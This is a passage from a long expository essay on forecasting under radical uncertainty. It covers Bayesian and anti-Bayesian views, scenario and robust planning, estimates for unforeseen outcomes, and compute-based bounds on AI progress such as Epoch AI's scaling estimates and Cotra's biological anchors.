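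A good record on other questions is not enough to show that a forecaster can be trusted on small risks, because ordinary scoring hardly detects when those risks are exaggerated. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. The first reports it exactly, while the second never goes below 1 percent and so overstates a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. An examiner would need about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be fairly sure that the first forecaster would score better.

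Narayanan and Kapoor are more favourable to forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark scores or economic effects, because such events are neither unique nor rare and forecasters can build a track record. They worry instead about how the milestones are defined. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96 percent probability to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, and they agreed, but only because the question defined parity as performance on graduate examinations. Their position is therefore much narrower than Deutsch's and allows for forecasting trends.

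They want governments to choose measures that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they develop this into a policy of resilience, which aims to make society able to absorb harm from any source and recover. They also want governments to reduce uncertainty, for example by collecting incident reports. They oppose limiting advanced AI to a few developers, partly because that would create single points of failure.

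One reader of the 2024 essay asked how, if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can say that restricting AI development would probably increase it. The reader also asked why a good policy shouldn't have to work even if the risk is high. The first question is serious because the claim about restrictions is itself a forecast, with no better reference class than the forecasts they reject.

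The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz makes a different complaint in Véliz and Green's *Prophecy* (2026), a podcast conversation about her book of that name. She calls public predictions "power plays in disguise". When a technology executive announces that everyone will soon use AI for everything, she regards it as a sales pitch. People who believe the prediction buy the product for fear of missing out, which helps make it come true. Hiring software can also make its predictions about individuals come true. If many employers use similar software and it rates an applicant as unemployable, nobody hires the applicant, and the rating looks accurate.

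This is Popper's Oedipus effect, but here the forecaster has a stake in the outcome. Véliz accepts predictions about populations, for public health or supply chains, but wants limits on predictions about individuals. She advises companies to prepare for an uncertain future instead of trying to predict it. Her argument gives people a reason to ask who gains from a forecast, but it does not show that the forecast is false, since an executive with shares to sell may still be right about how fast computing power will grow.

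### Planning without odds

Kay and King advise people to begin with a "reference narrative", which *Revisiting subjective probabilities*, in the newsletter Blueprint, describes as a story about the path a person or firm is on and what they can realistically expect from it. On this view, risk is the chance that the story will not come true, and a good plan can survive that. King gives the example of banks, which ran down their cash reserves and operated with thin capital before the financial crisis, so losses from any source could bring them down. Regulators have since forced them to hold larger safety margins, which help whether or not anyone can predict the next crisis.

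Scenario planners write several stories about the future. Herman Kahn developed the practice at RAND after the Second World War, when planners had no experience of nuclear war to draw on. He hoped imagined futures would give them what he called "ersatz experience". In a common version, planners choose the two things they are most unsure about, take both extremes of each, and describe the four worlds that result. They then work backwards to ask how each could have come about. Planners judge scenarios by whether they are plausible and challenging, and do not present them as predictions.

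In robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND described in 2003, analysts use a computer model to test a proposed policy under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. They look for the futures in which it does badly, change the policy to deal with them, and test it again. They often compare policies by regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best available choice for that future. Water managers on the Colorado River have used the method because experts could not agree on the odds of future droughts.

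The table illustrates the idea with a small example that uses invented figures. A government must decide how to prepare for AI that can do office work. Each entry gives the total cost in billions, with the regret in brackets.

| Policy | AI progress slows | Progress continues at its present rate | Progress accelerates | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 20 (0) | 90 (50) | 50 |
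| Start a large retraining programme now | 30 (30) | 30 (10) | 40 (0) | 30 |
| Start small and expand if office jobs disappear | 8 (8) | 22 (2) | 50 (10) | 10 |

If progress accelerates, the large programme is the cheapest policy, at 40. Waiting costs 90, so its regret is 50. Even without probabilities, the choice of policy depends on the rule used to compare them. A planner who wants to limit regret would choose the small programme, which is never the best choice but is never more than 10 worse than the best. A planner who wants to limit the highest possible cost would choose the large programme, which never costs more than 40.

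The choice also depends on which futures are on the list. Suppose somebody adds a fourth future in which AI also takes the jobs that people have retrained for, and the three policies cost 100, 130 and 135. The small programme now has a largest regret of 35, against 30 for the large one, so the choice changes. Running thousands of futures through a computer helps only partly, because the computer varies only the factors that somebody has put into the model. Robust decision making does not need agreed odds, but it still has Shackle's problem with the list.

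Recent reviews of AI progress use scenarios in a similar way. Bengio and colleagues draw on scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute. In their executive summary, they give possible causes for two of the paths to 2030 but do not assign them probabilities. A shortage of data or energy could slow progress, and AI systems that speed up AI research could accelerate it.

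Sarma and colleagues go further and advise governments to treat forecasts of AGI as tools for building scenarios. They point out that defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is. They also want governments to name in advance the events that would make them revise their plans, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own or carrying out more than half of AI research. Triggers like these allow the third policy in the table to start small.

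### Whether every choice implies odds

Chivers, a science writer, found Kay and King's advice so strange that he wondered whether he and they were talking about different things. He thinks people can always start from a base rate, the frequency of an event in similar cases. Pakistan has about 32 million households, so a house picked at random had a one in 32 million chance of being bin Laden's, and analysts could have raised that figure as evidence came in. Kay and King say "I don't know" is the sensible answer to whether there will be another global financial crisis within ten years. Chivers counts roughly two in the past century, so he would start from a 20 percent chance and adjust it.

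Chivers also argues that probabilities can leave room for surprise. Before Bolivia's 2020 election, forecasters at psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project gave four named candidates chances of 27, 31, 16 and 23 percent, and kept 3 percent for any other outcome. Chivers says that 3 percent may have been too low, but that evidence should decide whether it was.

His other objection is that words such as "likely" make it impossible to tell when a forecaster was wrong. The CIA analyst Sherman Kent ran into this problem in 1951, when his office reported a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, their figures ranged from 20 to 80 percent. Friedman and Zeckhauser add that people still need odds when the wording is vague, because someone who has to act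 on "between 40 and 80 percent", with no other information, should behave as if the probability were 60 percent.

The table supports this up to a point. If a planner considers slow progress and steady progress equally likely, the small programme has the lowest expected cost only when the probability of acceleration is between about 11 and 60 percent. Someone who chooses it to save money is therefore acting as if the probability were in that range. Even choosing which scenarios to consider involves judging how likely they are. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that governments don't worry much about alien invasions, and the obvious reason is that they consider one very unlikely.

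Kay and King can reply that a range of 15 to 50 percent is very wide. A planner can choose well without narrowing it, and an official who announced 32 percent would be claiming knowledge that nobody has. In a note for New York University on *Radical Uncertainty*, his book with Kay, King calls this "spurious precision". His example is COVID-19, where people knew that pandemics were likely but did not know enough to put a probability on a virus emerging in Wuhan in December 2019.

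That example supports King's argument less than he wants. Nobody could have given useful odds for an event described so exactly, but a forecaster could have counted past pandemics and estimated the chance of one in a given decade. Governments needed that estimate to decide how many masks to store.

In notes to his review of the book, *John Kay and Mervyn King* (2021), the philosopher Quassim Cassam recommends David Omand's *How Spies Think* for a more sympathetic account of Bayesian reasoning in intelligence work, and suggests comparing Kay and King's discussion of Abbottabad with Obama's own account. According to *Obama was ‘50-50’ certain about OBL’s presence in Abbottabad* (Ahmad, 2020), Obama's memoir shows that he and his team were only "50-50" certain when he ordered the raid, which sounds more like a rough estimate than a refusal to give one.

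Chivers would not object to a book that only told people to be humbler about precise numbers. He suspects that he and Kay and King know different people. He meets pundits who never commit to a number, while they presumably meet bankers who trust their models completely.

### Scenarios with forecasts attached

J. Peter Scoblic, who studies strategic foresight, and Tetlock proposed a way to use scenarios and forecasts together in *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020). They consider scenarios too broad to act on. RAND had described four possible Chinas in 2050, which it called triumphant, ascendant, stagnant and imploding, and no government can prepare fully for all four. Forecasts, by contrast, are too narrow. A forecaster needs a question so precise that a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it means, and few questions about the distant future are that precise. Even the best forecasters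 do little better than chance on events three to five years away.

Scoblic and Tetlock therefore suggest writing a cluster of short-term questions for each scenario. For the scenario of a triumphant China, they asked whether China would control Itu Aba, an island held by Taiwan, at the end of 2020, and whether China's economy would grow by more than 10 percent in 2023. Forecasters give each question a probability and update it. If the probabilities in a cluster all shift in favor of its scenario, planners give that scenario more weight. China did not take the island, and its economy grew by about 5 percent in 2023. Both results count slightly against a triumphant China in 2050, though neither rules it out.

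Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) applies the idea to the pandemic. Planners could imagine a quick return to normal life or years of disruption that would undo globalisation. They could then ask forecasters how likely an effective vaccine was by the following spring, and prepare for long disruption if forecasters thought it unlikely. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, tried a simplified version for technology policy. Its *Future Indices* describes Foretell, a pilot project that linked broad scenarios to near-term questions and asked a crowd of forecasters to answer them.

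The method depends on choosing the right signs to watch, and people are poor at recognising important events when they happen. Axios notes that no journalist wrote about the 2012 paper describing the gene-editing technique CRISPR, although its discoverers won a Nobel Prize eight years later. Planners also have to imagine a scenario before they can write questions for it, and in 1935 nobody would have asked forecasters whether chemists would find barium in uranium.

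## The case for giving probabilities even to the unforeseen

Bayesians agree with Popper that a forecaster cannot describe a discovery before it is made. But they think she should still set aside some probability for it, and that she has to decide how much.

### Belief as something people act on

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey set out this view in 1926. He held that a probability measures how strongly a person believes something, and that people's actions reveal it. In his example, a traveller at a crossroads thinks he knows the right road but isn't certain, and he sees someone across the fields who could tell him. The surer he is, the shorter the distance he will walk to ask. Suppose the wrong road would delay him by 60 minutes and he would spend at most 15 minutes on the detour. He is acting as if the chance of being wrong is 15/60, so his degree of belief in his road is 75 percent.

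The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti based his argument on betting prices. Suppose a woman will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if an AI model passes an examination, and 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it fails. If she buys both, she spends $1.20, collects one dollar and loses 20 cents whatever happens. A bookmaker can guarantee a loss like this for anyone whose prices break the rules of probability, but for no one else. The argument shows only that the prices must be consistent with each other. A man who would pay 99 cents for the first ticket and one cent for the second meets that requirement, even if he knows nothing about the model.

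Leonard Savage, an American statistician, combined the two ideas in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He listed conditions that a rational person's preferences should meet, and proved that anyone who meets them all chooses as if he had one definite probability for every event. One condition is that the person can rank any two options. Critics of precise probabilities usually attack this condition, because the theorem does not cover someone who cannot say which of two gambles is better.

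Savage did not think anyone could apply the theory to life as a whole. Taken literally, "look before you leap" would require a person to compare every possible plan for the rest of his life, and Savage thought people could not even plan a picnic that way. He meant the theory for "small worlds", in which someone has reduced a problem to a short list of possibilities. His example was a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and wonders whether the sixth is rotten. Kay and King regard this restriction as a reason to keep probabilities out of most business and political decisions.

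But people often have to decide before they have a complete list of possible outcomes. When engineers warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, they had no large trials from which to calculate odds, and NASA still had to launch or wait. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on public risk assessment, compares those engineers to people worried about AI. It argues that when doing nothing is also a choice, there is no alternative to rough probabilities drawn from expert judgement. This overstates the case a little, because robust decision making compares policies without agreed odds, though someone must still judge which futures are worth testing.

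### What a forecaster can expect to learn

Bayesians also have a rule for changing probabilities when evidence arrives. Each hypothesis becomes more or less probable according to how well it predicted that evidence. The rule limits what a forecaster can expect her own future opinions to be.

Suppose she gives a 30 percent chance that AI systems will be running a chemistry laboratory without human help by 2030. A trial will take place next month. She thinks it has a 20 percent chance of success, and success would raise her forecast to 70 percent. Failure must then lower it to 20 percent, because 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 20 = 30. In general, for a hypothesis H and possible evidence E,

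P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E).

A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she expects she might hold tomorrow. If she expected to be at 40 percent on average after a trial, she would already have reason to say 40 percent now. This means that she cannot already be using what she has yet to learn, a point Popper would have recognised.

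The rule allows a rise and a fall to have different probabilities. This forecaster will probably lower her estimate, since the trial will probably fail, but failure would lower it by only ten points, while success would raise it by 40. Her average revision, weighted by probability, is still zero, as the rule requires.

She can foresee the typical size of the revision. Its standard deviation is the square root of 0.2 × 40² + 0.8 × 10², which is 20 points. She can also calculate how much her forecast should move before the question is settled. If probabilities are written as numbers between 0 and 1 and she starts at p, the expected sum of her squared revisions is p × (1 − p). Starting from 30 percent, that is 0.21, so if her forecast always moved by ten points, it would take 21 moves on average to reach 0 or 100 percent. A forecaster can check her own habits against this total over many questions.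 If her estimates move much more, she is reacting to noise, and if they move much less, she is learning too slowly.

If forecasters revise their forecasts several times in the same direction on a single question, that proves little, because evidence for something true often accumulates. If this happens on many unrelated questions, they are probably leaving out something they could have allowed for.

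All of this assumes the forecaster can list what she might learn. She has planned what to do if the laboratory trial succeeds and what to do if it fails, but she has no plan for a result that makes her think of a hypothesis she had never considered.

### A number for "none of the above"

In *New Theory about Old Evidence*, Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) illustrate the difficulty with a food inspector who tests restaurant dishes for salmonella. She assumes that a clean kitchen infects 1 percent of its dishes and a careless one 20 percent. All five dishes she tests are positive. The probability of this result is one in ten billion for a clean kitchen and about one in 3,000 for a careless one. If she initially thought the two kinds of kitchen equally likely, she should now be more than 99.9999 percent sure that this one is careless.

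But then it occurs to her that her test strips may be contaminated, in which case five positives were certain. If she gives the three hypotheses equal initial probabilities, the probability of a careless kitchen falls to about 0.03 percent and that of contaminated strips rises to more than 99.9 percent, even though she has learned nothing new about the dishes. Her earlier near-certainty depended entirely on assuming that one of her two original hypotheses was true.

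Ordinary Bayesian updating could not have produced this change. A hypothesis missing from the list effectively has a probability of zero, and because updating multiplies probabilities, no evidence can raise it. The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore advised reserving zero for logical impossibilities. In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony proposed adding a catch-all hypothesis to the list, so that a new theory could take its probability from the catch-all without changing the relative probabilities of the other theories. He also advised against assigning the catch-all a numerical probability.

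Wenmackers and Romeijn agree with him because the inspector cannot judge how plausible "something else" is without a specific theory behind it to compare with her others. She also cannot tell how well it predicts her evidence. Contaminated strips would make five positives certain, while strips that had stopped working would make them impossible, and the catch-all includes both. Without these numbers she cannot calculate the probability of any hypothesis on her list, though she can still calculate how the listed ones compare with one another. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that her probabilities are then conditional on the truth being on the list.

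A forecaster of AI is in the same position. Suppose she considers only slow, steady and accelerating progress, and gives steady progress a 50 percent chance if one of the three descriptions is right. If she gives the catch-all between 5 and 40 percent, her unconditional probability for steady progress is between 30 and 47.5 percent. If she can't put an upper limit on the catch-all, her probability for steady progress could be as low as zero.

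Giving the catch-all a definite probability creates another problem, which worried the philosopher John Earman. If a forecaster starts with 10 percent for the catch-all and each new theory takes half of what remains, only about 0.3 percent is left after five discoveries. The sixth theory would then start with a very low probability, although five surprises should make people expect another. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid this by leaving the catch-all's probability open, so it could even be close to 100 percent.

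Wenmackers and Romeijn's proposal also has a technical drawback. Under the usual conditions, a Bayesian who keeps collecting evidence is guaranteed to end up making the same predictions as the true hypothesis, provided it was on the list. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that their version loses this guarantee, and offers another that keeps a form of it.

Forecasters can sometimes use experience to estimate the probability of an unforeseen outcome. Tetlock's team gave a 3 percent chance that the winner of the Bolivian election would be someone not on its list, and anyone could check that figure against many past elections in which outsiders entered late. Such estimates depend on a record of similar lists and how often the answer was not on them.

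### Counting the kinds seen once

Forecasters can estimate the chance of seeing something new from the observations they already have. Alan Turing found the method while breaking codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, and his assistant I. J. Good published it in 1953. If exactly n₁ kinds have turned up only once in N observations, the chance that the next observation is of a new kind is about n₁/N. A naturalist who has caught 100 butterflies, including 12 species she has caught only once, should give about a 12 percent chance that the next butterfly belongs to a species she has not caught.

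To see why, imagine that one of the 100 butterflies, picked at random, was the last one caught. It would have been a new species only if none of the other 99 belonged to the same species, which is true of 12 of the 100. The statistician Harris calculated the sampling error of the complementary estimate, 1 − n₁/N, which is the share of the population belonging to species already seen. Good and Toulmin extended the method to larger future samples. Researchers later used this kind of reasoning to estimate how many words Shakespeare knew, including those he never wrote down.

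Zabell (1992), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, asks how a Bayesian can justify any such estimate, given that nobody can have a prior belief about a species they have never heard of. He starts from a rule that the mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838. An urn starts with one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back with another, which is a new colour if the drawn ball was black and the same colour as the drawn ball otherwise. After 100 draws the urn holds 101 balls, and the chance of another new colour is 1/101. If the black ball counts as 14 ordinary balls, the chance is 14/114, or about 12 percent, as in the butterfly example.

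De Morgan did not explain why anyone should reason this way. Zabell found a justification in the mathematician J. F. C. Kingman's work on genetics. A naturalist who has never seen or heard of a giant panda has no opinion about it, but she can have an opinion about how common the most common species is likely to be, and the second most common. So she can assign probabilities to patterns of repetition, such as two species seen three times each and four seen once, without naming any species. De Morgan's rule follows from one natural choice of these probabilities.

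The method assumes exchangeability, which means that the order of the observations carries no information. Kingman proved that someone who ignores both the order and the names is in effect treating the observations as random draws from a population whose proportions are unknown but fixed. Some estimates need further assumptions. For example, *On Estimating the Probability of Discovering a New Species* (Chao, 1981) studied the case where every species is equally common and the sampler puts each specimen back before drawing the next.

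Technology seldom satisfies even the basic condition. Physicists could not have found fission by neutrons before they found the neutron, so the order of discoveries matters. Each discovery also changes what people can find next, and researchers choose where to look. The estimate depends, too, on how broadly a historian defines the categories. One historian might sort 100 advances in AI into narrow categories and find 12 with one member each, while another might sort the same advances into broad categories and find only three with one member each. Their estimates of the chance of a new kind would be 12 and 3 percent. Neither estimate would show whether the new kind was a small trick or something on the scale of fission.

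So the estimate is less useful for scientific discovery than for repeated events in a fairly stable setting, such as the kinds of fault that users report in software. But it does disprove the claim that nobody can ever give a well-founded probability to an event they cannot describe. Little guidance exists for harder cases. In *Incompletely Known Sample Spaces*, Smithson (2019) found very few guidelines for forming beliefs about an incomplete list of outcomes, and very little research on how people do it.

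### Allowing for a broken model

A forecaster who uses a model can also ask how likely the model is to be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, were concerned with extreme risks, including the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. When scientists calculate a tiny probability of disaster, they have calculated it on the assumption that their argument is sound. If A means that the argument is sound and X is the disaster, the full probability is

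P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report gives a catastrophe a probability of one in a billion. If a reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, the total probability is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the published figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error.

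One in a thousand is a low estimate of how often scientists make mistakes. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. The share of flawed papers is higher, because many flaws don't require retraction. Hospital staff get doses wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time, even though lives depend on the calculations.

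The same formula works for a forecast range. Suppose a model gives a range that should contain the true value 90 percent of the time. The forecaster thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the model is sound, and that if it isn't, the range will still contain the true value half the time. The overall probability that the range contains the true value is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.82, so she should present it as an 82 percent range.

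The 50 percent is the least reliable number in this calculation, because it describes how the world behaves when the forecaster has misunderstood it. Without it, she can still say that the range has at least a 72 percent chance of being right, if it always misses when the model fails, and at most a 92 percent chance, if it never does. Widening the range helps less than one might expect. If it still contained the outcome in only half of the cases where the model fails, she would have to make it so wide that it would certainly contain the outcome when the model holds, just to get back to 90 percent.

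Breaking the argument into parts makes the chance of failure easier to judge. Ord and colleagues distinguish the background theory, the model built on it, and the calculations. For an AI forecast, the theory might be that more effective compute produces more capable systems, the model might be a constant growth rate, and the calculations might be done in a spreadsheet. If a forecaster gives these parts a 95, 90 and 98 percent chance of being right, the whole argument has about an 84 percent chance of being sound. The 98 percent for the calculations may be too high, since audits of working spreadsheets found errors in nearly nine out of ten.

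A second argument reduces the risk if it can fail only for different reasons. If two independent models each have a 20 percent chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is only 4 percent. But AI forecasters mostly use the same data on computing power and the same benchmarks, so their models may well be unsound for the same reasons. The judgement that a model is 80 percent reliable can also be wrong. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that no argument can fully account for its own flaws, because that would take a further argument, which could also be flawed.

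### Possibilities missing from the list

Some philosophers think these methods treat an unconceived possibility too much like an ordinary uncertain one. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, use the term "limited awareness" for not having conceived of every relevant possibility. They imagine a conservationist in Australia who considers releasing a moth that may eat an invasive cactus, the prickly pear. She lists two possibilities, that the moth eats the cactus and that it doesn't, and gives the first a probability of 90 percent. Her probabilities are consistent, but she hasn't considered that the moth might eat native plants and become a pest itself. A moth released in Australia in the 1920s wiped out the cactus, but some other imported species caused harm.

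When somebody mentions native plants, she can follow a rule that the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013, which is to make room for a new possibility while keeping the old ones in the same proportions. Shackle's investor followed this rule when she thought of a fourth outcome and scaled down her first three probabilities. Shackle thought it absurd that the investor had to change her numbers at all. Karni and Vierø would answer that she has not changed her mind about how the first three compare.

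Karni and Vierø's rule works badly when the new idea is a new route to an old outcome. In 1934 a physicist might have given atomic power by 1950 a 2 percent chance. If he had then read Noddack's suggestion that a uranium nucleus might split and taken it seriously, he would have had good reason to raise that figure, even without a new experiment. His two outcomes, atomic power by 1950 and no atomic power by 1950, already covered every possibility, so raising the figure would have changed the ratio between their probabilities, which the rule forbids. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson examine whether the cautious Bayesian habit of changing only the beliefs the evidence bears on can be extended to new ideas, and they do not think the rule holds in general.

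Steele and Stefánsson are more optimistic about preparing for surprises. A person can't predict which new idea she will have, but she can learn in which situations new ideas tend to come up. For example, they think the history of innovation suggests that capturing carbon dioxide and storing it underground, a fairly new technology, could have consequences nobody is aware of yet. They argue that a fairly standard Bayesian theory can handle this kind of expectation. De Canson goes further in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* and argues that the theory doesn't need amending at all. On her view, people who become aware of something new are learning to draw finer distinctions within what they already believed possible. A catch-all is then a perfectly good proposition, and thinking of a new theory divides it into smaller parts.

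Others replace single numbers with imprecise probabilities. A person then has a set of probability assignments, and counts one option as better than another only if every assignment in the set agrees. In the retraining example from the previous section, an official who can say only that the probability of acceleration is between 15 and 50 percent can still choose the small programme. If she can say only that it is between 5 and 70 percent, she cannot identify a best option, because some of her assignments favour waiting and others favour the large programme.

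Anthony DiGiovanni argued in a 2025 series of essays that people who want to do the most good for everyone, over all future time, are usually in the second official's position. An action has many long-run effects that they have never thought of, and he sees no justification for assuming that these cancel out or for settling on a best guess. He concludes that their probabilities should be so imprecise that which of two actions is better will often depend on which of the permitted probability assignments is used.

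*Unawareness as a computational constraint*, an online essay, is more hopeful. It treats unawareness as an ordinary failure to think everything through, and suggests that people tend to think of the most important considerations first. If so, they can stop once the chance that a further consideration would reverse their decision is small enough. The essay concedes that people judge importance by their own standards, which may be mistaken. For example, physicists thinking about atomic power in the early 1930s considered accelerators and beryllium before they thought of what mattered most.

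DiGiovanni's argument is also much stronger for the total consequences of an action than for a question such as whether an AI model will reach a given score within two years. All the possible answers to that question are known from the start. Events no one has thought of can still affect the odds, but the forecaster knows what she is estimating and will find out whether she was right.

### A debate about "P(doom)"

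Liron Shapira, a software engineer who believes advanced AI may well kill everyone, debated Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg on his podcast *Doom Debates* in 2024. Masrani has a doctorate in machine learning, Chugg was working on one in statistics and machine learning, and both use probability in technical work. Masrani praised Bayesian methods in statistics and engineering, but he and Chugg object to using them as a general account of what people should believe.

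Shapira began with his usual question about "P(doom)", the probability of a catastrophe that ends humanity or its civilisation. Chugg declined to answer, saying that any number he gave would be a hunch that changed from day to day, and that he would not want to defend or bet on it. Masrani objects on principle to putting numbers on his beliefs, but he placed the danger from superintelligent AI in the same category as the Mayan apocalypse.

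Shapira then asked about human extinction from any cause in the next hundred years. He compared life to walking across a rickety bridge and put the chance of collapse above 5 percent. Masrani would not say whether he thought the chance was more than one in a million. Like Deutsch, Chugg accepts odds for an asteroid impact but not for geopolitics, which he said has no good statistical model. He was still worried about nuclear war.

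Shapira tried to show that his guests had degrees of belief whether or not they gave numbers. Masrani had called the bridge solid, and Shapira asked whether he would have said so on the worst evening of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. Masrani said no. A Bayesian would say he had already judged one situation more dangerous than the other, and Shapira saw no reason not to put such judgements on a scale. He thinks of his own mind as holding many weighted hypotheses at once, all of which contribute to every prediction.

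Masrani answered that a feeling of confidence is not a probability. He was willing to say how strongly he believed something and why, but he objected to attaching numbers to feelings because people then compare things that should not be compared, such as a calculated risk from asteroids and a guess about AI. He thought Shapira should ask for reasons, because a number adds almost nothing to them.

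A few comparisons are enough to put a probability within a range. Someone who thinks a nuclear war this century is less likely than rolling a six, but more likely than rolling three sixes in a row, has put its probability between about 0.5 and 17 percent. To get a single figure from Savage's theorem, he would have to compare it with every other gamble as well, and Chugg could reasonably say that he has no stable opinion about most of them. That is a good argument for imprecise probabilities, but it does not support Masrani's refusal to say whether extinction is more likely than one in a million, because that question requires only one comparison.

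People who refuse to state the comparison still make it implicitly in their decisions. A government that pays for both asteroid defence, where Chugg accepts odds, and preventing nuclear war, where he doesn't, has to divide its money between them in every budget.

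## The case for bounding AI progress by trends in compute and algorithms

Bayesians can put a probability on almost any question, but they need something to base it on. Many AI forecasters base theirs on measurable quantities. They estimate how much compute developers will have, how much they will need, and how far chips and methods can improve before they reach physical limits. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, argues in *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* that useful compute matters more to progress than anything else, and that AI performance will probably become fairly predictable on broad measures, at least over short periods.

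Discoveries that are unpredictable individually could still add up to a predictable rate of progress. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue that algorithmic efficiency has risen largely through many small improvements rather than a few breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind most present language models. If so, a forecaster can estimate the overall rate without foreseeing each discovery, just as Knight's champagne maker knows roughly how many bottles will burst but not which ones. The comparison works only while small improvements dominate, since one very large improvement would break the trend.

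These forecasters use three kinds of bound. An input bound is the most compute that developers could assemble by a given date with the chips, power and money available, so it rules out larger training runs by then. A sufficiency bound is an amount of compute that would be enough to produce some ability. Once developers have that much, a lack of compute can no longer explain why they lack the ability. A physical limit is a point beyond which chips or methods cannot improve, so it rules out trends that continue forever. None of the three sets a minimum amount of compute for human-level AI, so a forecaster who accepts them all still cannot exclude a discovery next year that produces it with the compute developers already have.

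### What chips, power and money allow

The best-known bound on inputs comes from Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (August 2024). Sevilla and colleagues asked whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year, and estimated the largest training run that each of several constraints would allow.

| Constraint | Supply expected by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
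|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | Equivalent of 20 to 400 million Nvidia H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (pieces of words) | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays between steps of the computation | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

In "Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?", Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times its estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Epoch expected power to run short before anything else.

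The power estimate shows how such a bound accounts for improvements in technology. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train on 16,000 chips, which needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times as large. But Sevilla and colleagues expected chips to do four times as much work per unit of energy by 2030, and simpler number formats to double that gain. They also expected training runs to last three times as long, which spreads the energy use over more time. Together these changes reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run needs about 200 times as much power as Llama, or roughly 6 gigawatts. All US data centres were then using about 20 gigawatts.

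Forecasters can estimate supplies like these because people build them slowly. Epoch AI estimated that new electricity would arrive three to five years after a decision to expand the power supply, so most of the power for 2030 depends on decisions made by 2027. The bound is still soft, because it is an estimate of what developers could do if they spent hundreds of billions of dollars, and a developer willing to pay for new power stations could exceed it. But a run of 10³³ FLOP in 2030 would be 500 times the highest figure for power in the table, and no discovery about algorithms would make the electricity available.

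Epoch AI's later report, *AI in 2030*, again finds that the trends in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy can feasibly continue to 2030. Epoch AI's most recent figures support rapid growth less clearly. *AI scaling*, a page that collects its current findings, estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If training runs grow fivefold a year while chip supply grows 2.5-fold, the largest run must double either its share of the supply or its duration each year, an eightfold increase over three years.

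Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* estimates that AI companies divide their electricity about equally between training, experiments and serving users. Moving all of it to training would therefore roughly triple the power available for training, but leave none for serving users. Any further increase in training compute would have to come from longer runs or from one developer buying a larger share of the chips. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum essay, forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. On that forecast, repeating the growth of the six or so years after ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years.

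### Cotra's biological anchors

An input bound does not show what the compute could achieve. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how much compute it would take to train a "transformative" model with the methods of 2020. Copies of such a model would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Because the human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, she worked from estimates of the computation that went into producing it, which she called anchors.

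The smallest anchor is the computation a brain performs as a person grows up. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, and a person takes about a billion seconds (32 years) to reach peak productivity, the total is 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra expected engineers to do worse than nature, so she set the median a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷. She then reduced the probability of amounts companies could already afford, because some company would probably have built such a model if so little compute were enough. This raised the median to about 10²⁸.

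The largest anchor is evolution. Cotra assumed that the typical ancestor was like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs about 10⁴ FLOP a second, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Together they would have performed about 10²⁵ FLOP a second. The first neurons appeared about 600 million years, or 10¹⁶ seconds, ago, which gives a total of about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Three more anchors start from the brain's speed and use what engineers know about training neural networks. The formula is

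training FLOP = F × H × N.

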